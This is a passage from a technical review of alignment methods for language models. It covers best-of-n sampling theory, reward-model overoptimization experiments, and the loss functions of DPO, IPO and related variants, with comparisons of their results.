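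At a fixed n, there is no general guarantee that best-of-n comes close to the optimal trade-off. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which it stays clearly away from that trade-off until n is about 50. The paper proposes choosing among the n candidates at random, with a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours high rewards. The result approaches the KL-penalized optimum at a rate of 1/n. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) works out which β a given n corresponds to. This β is roughly the standard deviation of the rewards divided by √(2 log n), so a developer has to square n to reduce β by about 30%.

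By the standards set out earlier, these theorems explained best-of-n's success after the fact. Researchers had already found that it matched or beat reinforcement learning at equal divergence, and Yang, Salamatian and colleagues present their proof as a reason for that finding. The theorems also assume that the reward used to select a response is the true measure of its quality.

### What happened with an imperfect reward model

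The main experiment on this assumption came before the theorems. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, to measure overoptimization without paying for huge numbers of human labels. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold score throughout.

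The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, Gao and colleagues described the curves as

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The best-of-n score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The constants a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the height of the peak could be forecast for other sizes. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and held when tested up to n = 60,000. This was a true advance prediction, but the curve had been fitted to data, and no theory of preference optimization had implied its shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the PPO formula also describes DPO-type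 training.

PPO and best-of-n performed differently at equal KL divergence. PPO needed far more divergence both to reach its peak and to decline from it. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how each method optimizes. Best-of-n searches close to the initial model, and its divergence grows roughly as log n. PPO changes the model a little at each step, building on the previous step, and without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A model can also drift in style or phrasing in ways that add to the divergence without changing either score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimized.

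The methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead. PPO at first needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher than that of best-of-n. A developer who wanted to stay close to the initial model would thus have chosen best-of-n, while one who cared only about the highest attainable quality would have chosen PPO.

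The optimality theorems are consistent with the first half of this result. If best-of-n is nearly as good as any policy can be at its divergence, PPO can at most roughly match its proxy score there. But the theorems don't predict how far short PPO would fall, because they describe an optimum, not the path of a training run. They also don't predict PPO's higher peak gold score, because they don't involve gold scores.

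Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty, so they were not maximizing the usual objective. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty separately. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score, as expected, but did not measurably change the gold score. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds more widely, getting closer to the optimum of this objective does not by itself produce better responses.

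Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the experiment to settle a question it had left open, namely how the damage depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, responses have normally distributed gold rewards, and the developer knows about them only through M comparisons. No method can then gain more than about

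$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of the rewards, K the KL divergence allowed and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), more optimization gains nothing and risks overoptimization. Since best-of-n has a divergence of about log n, the useful n grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The ceiling itself rises very slowly: leaving p aside, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 lifts it by about a quarter.

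They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward, both for best-of-n and for "policy tilting", which reweights responses by the exponential of their reward, as in π\*. Gao and colleagues had needed one curve for best-of-n and another for PPO. The new formula fits both best-of-n and policy tilting, which suggests that much of the earlier difference came from the path PPO takes toward the optimum rather than from the optimum itself.

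### Why more samples can make the response worse

As n grows, best-of-n becomes more likely to return responses that exploit reward model errors, even errors too rare to show up in the reward model's average accuracy. Suppose that one in 1,000 responses from the reference model is bad but gets the highest score from a faulty reward model. Best-of-n then returns such a response about 1% of the time with n = 10, 10% with n = 100, and 63% with n = 1,000.

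Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this into a bound. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. Let C measure coverage, as the average ratio between a good policy's probability for its own responses and the reference model's probability for them. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected true reward of best-of-n falls short of the good policy's by at most

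$$\frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term is the risk of not having drawn a good response yet, which shrinks with more samples. The second is the damage from reward errors, which grows with n because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it is under the reference model. Setting n near (C/ε)^(2/3) balances the two best and leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general for any n, although a shortfall proportional to ε is possible. If ε is 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046. Best-of-n does achieve a shortfall proportional to ε if no response is much rarer under the reference model than under the good policy, which is a stricter condition than good coverage on average.

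The weakness of best-of-n is that raising n both finds better candidates and loosens the only restraint on the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates these two effects. It replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, which depends on the square of the probability ratio and therefore penalizes large increases in probability much more severely. The optimum under the χ² penalty gives responses zero weight below a threshold reward and linearly increasing weight above it, whereas the KL penalty gives weights that grow exponentially with reward. The algorithm draws n responses to find the threshold, then draws again and accepts each response with a probability proportional to its weight. For a fixed penalty strength, drawing more samples does not worsen the algorithm's performance guarantee.

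The same analysis counts against the objective that RLHF and DPO share. Huang and colleagues point out that sampling from the exact KL-penalized optimum can also miss the better rate, for every choice of β. Solving that objective perfectly with an imperfect reward model would therefore not protect against this failure.

On GSM8K with an open reward model called OASST, the accuracy of best-of-n first rose with n and then fell, while the χ² method kept its gains. Gao and colleagues had already documented the fall, but the χ² method's stability was a real prediction, because the method was designed from the theory. The practical advantage is smaller than the theory suggests. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) notes that in those experiments best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the χ² method, or did as well with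 fewer samples. Part of the explanation is that answers to math problems are either right or wrong, and Huang and colleagues, including Block, had shown that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for such rewards.

For other tasks, Sriraman and Block argue that the earlier analysis used the wrong measures. Developers usually judge chat models by win rate rather than average reward, and they train reward models to order pairs correctly rather than to match a numerical score. Multiplying all rewards by ten would change ε but not which response best-of-n chooses. When Sriraman and Block measured the reward model by how often it orders a pair wrongly, and the output by win rate, best-of-n with a tuned n was optimal, and the χ² method could be arbitrarily worse than an alternative they propose. Too large an n still does harm under these measures. Their alternative prevents this by penalizing any policy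 that makes responses more than a chosen number of times as likely as the reference model does.

Both sets of theorems are correct, but they rank the methods in opposite orders because they use different criteria. Developers cannot use either set to choose n, because the right value depends on errors in the reward model that nobody can observe directly. The practical way to choose n is still to use held-out human judgments or problems with known answers.

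### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Drawing n responses for every prompt takes n times as much compute as drawing one, so several groups have trained models to produce the response best-of-n would select on the first try. The training target is then the best-of-n distribution, and the experiments are another test of whether methods with the same target give the same results.

Gui and colleagues drew eight responses per prompt from a fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and kept the best and the worst. The simplest way to use these responses is supervised fine-tuning on the best ones. In theory, this reproduces best-of-8 exactly, given unlimited data and exact optimization. In practice, training on a finite dataset barely improved on the reference model and fell far short of best-of-8.

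Their second loss also uses the losers. It resembles IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the log-ratios of the two responses in a pair, whereas DPO's loss always falls as the gap widens. Under best-of-n theory, the gap should average (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), or about 18 for n = 8, so there is no β to tune. The model learned much more from the same data with this loss. But because the loss constrains only the gap, training could reach the target while making both responses less likely, and the probability tended to shift to very long responses. BoNBoN, the method Gui and colleagues recommend, adds the two losses so that supervised fine-tuning keeps the winner's probability up.

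The BoNBoN paper compares its method with DPO and IPO on dialogue and on TL;DR summaries. The baselines were trained at several values of β, both on the original pairs and on the same best-and-worst pairs as BoNBoN. BoNBoN had the best trade-off between win rate and change from the reference model. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but only with larger side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect much of this change in length, which is another reason to distrust comparisons at equal KL.

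The result favours BoNBoN somewhat more than a practical test would. Gui and colleagues used the same existing reward model to relabel all the pairs, pick the best and worst responses, and measure the final win rates. Because they treated this model's scores as the truth, overoptimization could not occur. They also left PPO out of the comparison.

Other papers measure closeness to the target differently. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) treats imitation as an RLHF algorithm in its own right and minimizes the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted mix of the forward and reverse KL divergences. The mix matters only because the network can't match the target exactly. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) also fine-tunes a model to mimic best-of-n, so that it no longer has to generate n samples for each response.

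Selecting among a model's responses, without training it to imitate the selected ones, remains a strong competitor to training. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which plain best-of-n was competitive with well-tuned PPO in open-ended conversation, and takes this as a sign that the reference model has good coverage. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) drops the single reward score, and with it the Bradley-Terry assumption. It estimates how each of the n candidates would fare against each of the others, then chooses among them to do as well as possible against the strongest opponent. On TL;DR, this matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

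Whether training or selection should work better may depend on realizability, meaning whether the networks can represent the truth. Seamus, Raman and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning on good responses with best-of-n using a learned reward model in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, on a simplified task of generating bit strings. When the truth is realizable, fine-tuning learns faster, and its advantage grows with response length. When it is not, which method does better depends on how realizability fails. Gui and colleagues found that fine-tuning on winners did poorly at realistic lengths, but they selected with a perfect reward model, so their experiment does not test this prediction.

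## One family of loss functions for DPO and its variants

DPO uses a logistic function because the Bradley-Terry model does. Researchers soon tried other functions, and two frameworks now organize the resulting methods. ΨPO (psi preference optimization) applies a function to the probability that annotators prefer one response to another. GPO (generalized preference optimization) applies a function to the margin, which is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The frameworks are easy to confuse because their papers share several authors and both include a method called IPO (identity preference optimization), but they lead to different predictions.

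### A function of the preference probability

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from an objective that contains no reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. The objective compares a response with others drawn from μ, and Ψ converts the probability that annotators would prefer it in each comparison into a score.

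One choice of Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in rewards, so the first term becomes the average reward minus a constant, and the optimum is the one that RLHF and DPO share. Azar and colleagues object that the log-odds rise very steeply near certainty. Going from 98% to 98.7% raises them about as much as going from 50% to 60%. They propose Ψ(q) = q instead, which makes the objective the win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. The resulting method, IPO, doesn't assume Bradley-Terry.

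Methods in the ΨPO framework can have different optima. In the three-response example with β = 1, RLHF and DPO assign probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 to A, B and C. If the dataset's responses come from the reference model, IPO assigns 0.427, 0.317 and 0.256, which is much closer to the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. IPO needs a smaller β to move equally far from the reference model because win rates can differ by at most 1, while rewards can differ by any amount.

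IPO's optimum also depends on which responses the annotators compared, because a response's win rate depends on its opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for this optimum in terms of the preference probabilities, the reference model and the sampling distribution. Under the assumptions set out earlier, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the sampling distribution.

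### A function of the margin

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat reward modelling as a classification problem, in which the network sees two responses and has to say which one the annotator preferred. Gradient methods can't directly minimize the number of errors, so statisticians have long used convex functions of the margin as substitutes. Any such function f gives a loss for training a language model:

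$$\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big],\qquad \rho=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

| Method | f(z), with z = βρ the margin | Effect on a pair whose margin is already above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the logistic loss | Pushes it higher, with less and less force |
| IPO | (z − 1)², the squared loss | Pulls it back to 1 |
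| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z), the hinge loss | None |

The original SLiC method also had a supervised term, which this form omits. Tang and colleagues added the exponential, truncated squared and Savage losses from the classification literature, which no preference method had used.

They prove that, for every f, training the language model directly has the same optimum as RLHF with a reward model fitted by the same f. This extends the equivalence between RLHF and DPO to other losses, but only for methods that use the same loss. For example, IPO should match RLHF with a squared-loss reward model, but the theorem doesn't imply that IPO should match DPO.

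IPO belongs to both frameworks because of a result by Azar and colleagues. They proved that maximizing the KL-penalized win rate is equivalent to minimizing the average of (ρ − 1/(2β))² over labelled pairs, provided that both responses in each pair come independently from μ and that μ covers the same responses as the reference model. Tang and colleagues write the same loss as (βρ − 1)², so their β for IPO is twice as large.

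### A survey that merges the two

Raheja and Pochhi call the GPO formula, a convex function of the margin, "ΨPO" and credit it to Azar and colleagues. An earlier survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), correctly credits it to Tang and colleagues.

Raheja and Pochhi's list of contributions also includes a demonstration that DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO are special cases of this objective, but their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC. The other methods and PPO appear in a table whose caption describes them all as instances of the framework. The survey's formulas don't support that description. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it has no pairs and no margin. SimPO and ORPO don't use a reference model. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that train on the model's own responses.

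The survey bases its claim to be predictive on sorting methods by preference model, form of regularization and source of data, and tracing each known failure to a particular combination of these choices. But it gives two different causes for each of two failures. The introduction attributes mode collapse, a loss of variety in a model's responses, to overly strong KL penalties, while the table of failures attributes it to weak regularization and recommends a stronger penalty. The table is right about the KL-penalized objective. The introduction attributes likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses become less likely during training, to limited offline data, while the table attributes it to the shape of DPO's gradient. Because of these inconsistencies, a developer can't use the scheme to determine in advance which setting to avoid.

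### What happens when the labels are unanimous

Azar and colleagues made the clearest advance prediction in this literature, in a paper that was public in 2023. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, each with probability one half under the reference model, and annotators always prefer A. As with the single label discussed earlier, no finite reward gap fits these data, and dividing an infinite gap by β leaves it infinite. DPO's optimum therefore always returns A, however strong the penalty. IPO's optimum has a log-ratio gap of 1/(2β), which gives A a probability of σ(1/(2β)).

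The table shows A's optimal probability for various levels of agreement, assuming unlimited labels and using Azar and colleagues' β:

| Annotators who prefer A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.510 | 0.525 | 0.502 |
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.535 | 0.574 | 0.507 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.512 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.512 |

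With β = 10, DPO stays fairly close to the reference model even at 99% agreement and fails only when agreement is complete. Annotators rarely agree completely about a pair of responses, but they often appear to in a dataset, because a pair with only one label always shows 100% agreement. Even if a pair has three labels and 80% of annotators would prefer the better response, all three labels will favour it about half the time. The failure is therefore a form of overfitting, and it should be worst when the network can memorize individual pairs instead of learning from similar ones.

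The claim that β makes no difference also applies only in the limit. As DPO's margin grows, its gradient shrinks exponentially, so with plain gradient descent each further unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. After a fixed number of steps, a run with a larger β will still be closer to the reference model. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale small gradients, reduce this slowdown.

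Azar and colleagues also suggest why RLHF may suffer less, although its reward model has the same problem. Developers regularize reward models and stop training them early, so the fitted rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. On this account, RLHF is protected because its reward model is not fully optimized, and DPO lacks that protection.

According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), IPO's fixed target is too high for pairs whose responses are almost equally good and too low for pairs with a clear winner.

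Azar and colleagues tested their argument only on toy problems with no prompt and three or four possible responses. The main test used three responses, with one label for each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. They trained for 18,000 steps with Adam and repeated each run ten times. DPO ended up always choosing A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference model as β increased.

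Two further tests are less convincing. In one, Azar and colleagues report that DPO ignored the reference model's probability for a response missing from the data, while IPO's result depended on β. But in the printed dataset, A beats B once and B beats A once. The reference model already minimizes both losses on that data, so the dataset is probably misprinted.

The other test has four responses, with circular preferences among three of them. At β = 0.1, DPO chose a response that beats one rival 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. IPO chose the one that beats each rival 75% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total win rate, so DPO's optimum would also favour the response that IPO chose. The difference must come from how Azar and colleagues sampled the pairs or ran the training. They conclude that these examples are enough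 to prove that IPO is better suited to sampled preferences, but they leave tests on language models to future work.

When Tang and colleagues reran the three-response problem with β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses all converged on a single response. The squared, truncated squared and hinge losses stayed closer to the reference model. But the researchers add that real preferences are almost never certain, so DPO may still behave reasonably well in practice.

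### What tuning β can make up for

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model and every margin is zero. Near that point, Tang and colleagues approximate any smooth loss by the first terms of its Taylor series:

$$f(\beta\rho)\;\approx\; f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\rho+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

Since f′(0) is negative, the linear term decreases as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens. The quadratic term penalizes moving away from the reference model on the responses in the dataset. Completing the square turns the sum of these terms into IPO's loss with a different penalty strength, β′ = β f″(0)/|f′(0)|. For the logistic loss, this ratio is one half, so in Tang and colleagues' notation, DPO with β = 1 initially behaves like IPO with β = 0.5.

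The quadratic approximation is accurate for modest margins. At a margin of 1, DPO's loss is 0.313 and the quadratic is 0.318. At a margin of 3, DPO's loss is 0.049, but the quadratic has risen back to 0.318. With plentiful labels and 73% agreement, DPO settles at a margin of 1 and the matching version of IPO at 0.92, so they produce nearly the same model. With 99% agreement, the margins are 4.6 for DPO and 1.96 for IPO.

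This suggests that, for ordinary noisy preferences, changing the loss has largely the same effect as changing the penalty strength β. Variants should perform about equally when each has a well-chosen β, which may differ between them. At a fixed β, losses that stop increasing large margins, or shrink them, should keep the model closer to the reference model.

Tang and colleagues tested this on summarization. They treated an 11-billion-parameter preference model as ground truth, much as Gao and colleagues had used a gold reward model, and relabelled the training pairs with it. They then trained T5 language models with all six losses across a wide range of β, checking quality every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. For every loss, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the peaks were similar in height and came at similar divergences. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, so a single win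 rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, and small differences between the losses could have gone unnoticed.

The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and about 10 for most of the others. The direction of this difference fits the theory, but the Taylor ratio doesn't explain the details. The ratio implies a twofold difference between IPO and DPO, but the values of β that Tang and colleagues discuss are ten times apart, which is too coarse to check this. The exponential loss is a clearer problem, because its ratio is 1, the same as IPO's, yet it regularized about as weakly as DPO. A loss's behaviour at large margins predicted how strongly it regularized better than its shape at zero did.

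A second experiment used the original human labels for training and PaLM 2, a Google language model, to judge 2,000 summaries. The best β no longer appeared to differ between the losses, falling between 0.1 and 1 for all of them. Their peak performance was similar, and they performed about equally when compared directly at β = 0.1.

Tang and colleagues also explain that β controls KL divergence only loosely in offline training because the quadratic term covers only responses in the dataset. In their summarization runs, this term tracked the KL divergence when β was large but not when it was small. With a small β, the model drifted about equally far under all the losses, so IPO's stronger regularization did little to limit drift in the runs where drift was greatest.

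A different group tested the overfitting argument for IPO on larger models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β. IPO ended with lower KL divergence at the same β and suffered less from overoptimization. At 6.9 billion parameters, its quality hardly declined. The lower divergence is weak evidence for the argument, since IPO is more strongly regularized at equal β anyway. The smaller decline in quality is better evidence because it matches, on language models, a prediction made in advance.

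All three losses, including IPO, still showed overoptimization, and many runs with a weak penalty performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. In a separate toy experiment with a single preference pair, all three also moved probability to responses that were not in the data. Limiting the gap within a pair does not prevent this, as Gui and colleagues also found with their IPO-like loss.

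### Curvature and long training

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, make a stronger claim for the squared loss. They bound the distance between the trained model π and the optimum π\* of its own loss. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}}\;+\;e^{R}\,\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}$$

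where ε is how far the trained model's loss is above the minimum, C measures how poorly the data cover the optimum's responses, c is the curvature of the loss, and R is the largest log-ratio gap that the model can produce.

Curvature matters because when a loss is nearly flat, a large error may barely change it. DPO's loss is 0.0009 at a margin of 7 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so moving from one margin to the other has little effect on the training loss. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The theorem therefore gives IPO a better guarantee than DPO, and the advantage grows as DPO's margins increase.

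However, each loss has its own π\*. For the squared loss, π\* recovers the true reward only if preference probabilities rise linearly with the difference in rewards, which Agarwal and colleagues admit is less realistic than Bradley-Terry. The theorem describes how reliably a loss reaches its π\*, but doesn't show which π\* produces better responses. It also assumes realizability.

They tested the prediction on TL;DR with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, using Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the trained model's summaries with the starting model's. DPO and IPO improved at a similar rate at first. DPO peaked after about 2,000 of the 20,000 training steps and then collapsed, while IPO kept most of its gains. By the end of training, DPO's average log-ratio gap was 73 and IPO's was below 5. The estimated curvature was 0.00066 for DPO and 2 for IPO.

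These measurements support the explanation qualitatively, but the bound gives no useful numerical guarantee for DPO, because a gap of 73 makes the factor e^R larger than 10³¹. Earlier papers had already reported DPO's collapse, so the curvature theory explained it after the fact. Azar and colleagues had predicted IPO's advantage, though without a general bound.

The choice of β weakens the comparison. Agarwal and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each loss. DPO did best at 0.1. IPO's results differed little between settings, and Agarwal and colleagues show those at 0.5. By the Taylor conversion, that gives IPO about ten times DPO's regularization, so some of IPO's stability may come from a stronger penalty instead of a better-shaped loss. The judge's instructions also favoured very short summaries, which could exaggerate or hide differences in quality.

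Even so, Agarwal and colleagues' results are compatible with the near-ties that Tang and colleagues found. Both groups trained T5 models on summaries for 20,000 steps, but Agarwal and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, three to ten times higher than in Tang and colleagues' synthetic experiment. Their models probably reached much larger margins, where the losses differ. Tang and colleagues also compared the best results each loss could reach, and an early DPO checkpoint can match IPO on that measure.

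The practical case for IPO is thus mainly that it helps when training runs too long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends it for noisy labels and for training for several passes through the data. The advice about several passes fits these experiments well, but none of them varied label noise, so the advice about noisy labels depends on the argument that a single mistaken label looks like a unanimous preference.

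## What controlled comparisons of the loss functions found

Tang and colleagues' approximation implies that losses built on the margin should perform about equally once each has a well-chosen β. They tested this on one task with one family of models. Later comparisons cover more losses, models and tasks, but vary widely in how carefully the researchers tuned each loss.

Tuning matters a lot for DPO. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained several sizes of one model family across a dense grid of settings and concluded that developers must choose the learning rate and β separately for each model, dataset and evaluation goal. Loss on held-out preference pairs poorly predicted which settings would score well on benchmarks.

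An early comparison, *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024), did no such tuning. It trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, KTO (which learns from single responses marked good or bad) and CPO (which drops the reference model). KTO led on every benchmark except MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this study for using a fixed β and a single model size. KTO may have led only because that β suited it.

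### Eight losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight losses using the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning followed by training on a fixed set of preference pairs. For each loss they tried at least six values of β, usually with three or four learning rates, and reported the best result. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair. The researchers class APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT as pointwise losses, which push each response's score up or down separately. Most of the losses score a response by its log-ratio to the reference model, but SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, and ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)).

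ORPO and ASFT originally combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one loss with no β. Running them as separate stages raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. With a tunable β added, ORPO gained another 3.5 points and ASFT another 8.3 in the main experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. On TL;DR summaries, ASFT gained 43.4 points from the added β. A comparison between the original ASFT and a tuned DPO would therefore mostly have measured the effect of the missing β.

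The table gives the best score for each loss. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, and the math column averages six benchmarks.

| | Type | TL;DR, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Math, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
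| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

On TL;DR, the win rates range from 87.2% to 92.6%. GPT-4o judged only 500 summaries per model, so each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and seven of the eight losses are effectively tied. Scores this close to 100% also make a better loss harder to detect.

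On the 8B model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss, by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. The same was true on Mistral 7B, though sometimes narrowly. On AlpacaEval 2, IPO scored 24.5% and SimPO 23.1%, against 22.5% for Cal-DPO and 21.5% for NCA. Type did not explain all the differences in score. On Arena-Hard with Mistral, SimPO beat IPO, another pairwise loss, by 6.4 points, while IPO beat the pointwise Cal-DPO by only 3.2.

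The researchers ran a permutation test to check whether the 8B split could be luck. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, and the p-value is the share of these divisions in which the first group leads by at least as much as the pairwise group did. The real division had the largest lead on all four measures (AlpacaEval 2 with and without length control, Arena-Hard, and a set of multi-turn questions called MT-Bench). That gives p = 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest value the test can produce. The pairwise losses therefore took the top four places on each measure, but the p-value would be the same if they had led by only a tenth of a point. The four measures also provide less independent evidence than they seem to, because they all score the same eight models.

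Gorbatovski and colleagues see no clear separation on the 3B model, but their test gives the same minimal p-value there for Arena-Hard and the raw AlpacaEval 2 score, with gaps of about 1.5 points. The p-value is 0.057 for the length-controlled score and 0.44 for MT-Bench. The pattern seems to be present at 3B as well, but much weaker.

Each 8B score is the best of between 7 and 36 runs, which inflates it slightly. This can't explain why the pointwise losses scored lower, because they had at least as many runs. It may explain why ORPO came first, since its three best settings average only 25.7%, against 27.1% for IPO. A more serious concern is that the best settings were often at the edge of the range tested, so better ones may lie outside it. At 8B, three of the pointwise losses did best at the lowest learning rate, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest. On Mistral, however, all four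 pairwise losses did best at the lowest rate and still led.

In the math experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues checked final answers instead of using a judge model. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions. At 7B, the scores of the two types of loss overlapped. At 14B, the pairwise losses averaged 32.3% and the pointwise losses 30.8%. The pairwise lead came from harder problems. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, pairwise losses scored 54.2% to 55.0% and pointwise losses 50.3% to 51.2%. On the easier GSM8K, Cal-DPO had the highest score of the eight losses.

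They also took two further scores from recent papers and built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each. This is the cleanest test of the distinction because nothing else changes. At 14B, the pairwise version won both times, by 31.6% to 29.2% and by 28.4% to 27.5%. The researchers conclude that the type of loss matters most and the choice of score is secondary. Their conclusion holds for log-ratios and log-odds, but not for the second of the new scores, which replaces the usual KL divergence with forward KL. The pairwise loss built from that score finished 4.4 points behind DPO, a larger gap than changing only the type of loss ever produced.

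### An explanation that came after the result

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to how the losses respond when both scores in a pair shift together. Suppose the preferred response scores 5 and the rejected one 3. DPO's loss with β = 1 is 0.13. If both scores fall by 4, to 1 and −1, they still differ by 2 and DPO's loss is unchanged. ASFT's loss, −log σ(preferred) − log σ(−rejected), drops from 3.06 to 0.63. A pointwise loss therefore rewards the model for moving all the scores for a prompt up or down, even when their order is already right.

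If some prompts have generally higher scores than others, a pointwise loss makes the model use part of its capacity to remove that difference, which the researchers call prompt-specific bias. They argue that on hard tasks the model has no capacity to spare for this, so both types of loss perform alike, while on easy tasks it has enough for everything. In their account, removing the bias leaves too little capacity for the difficult pairs only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

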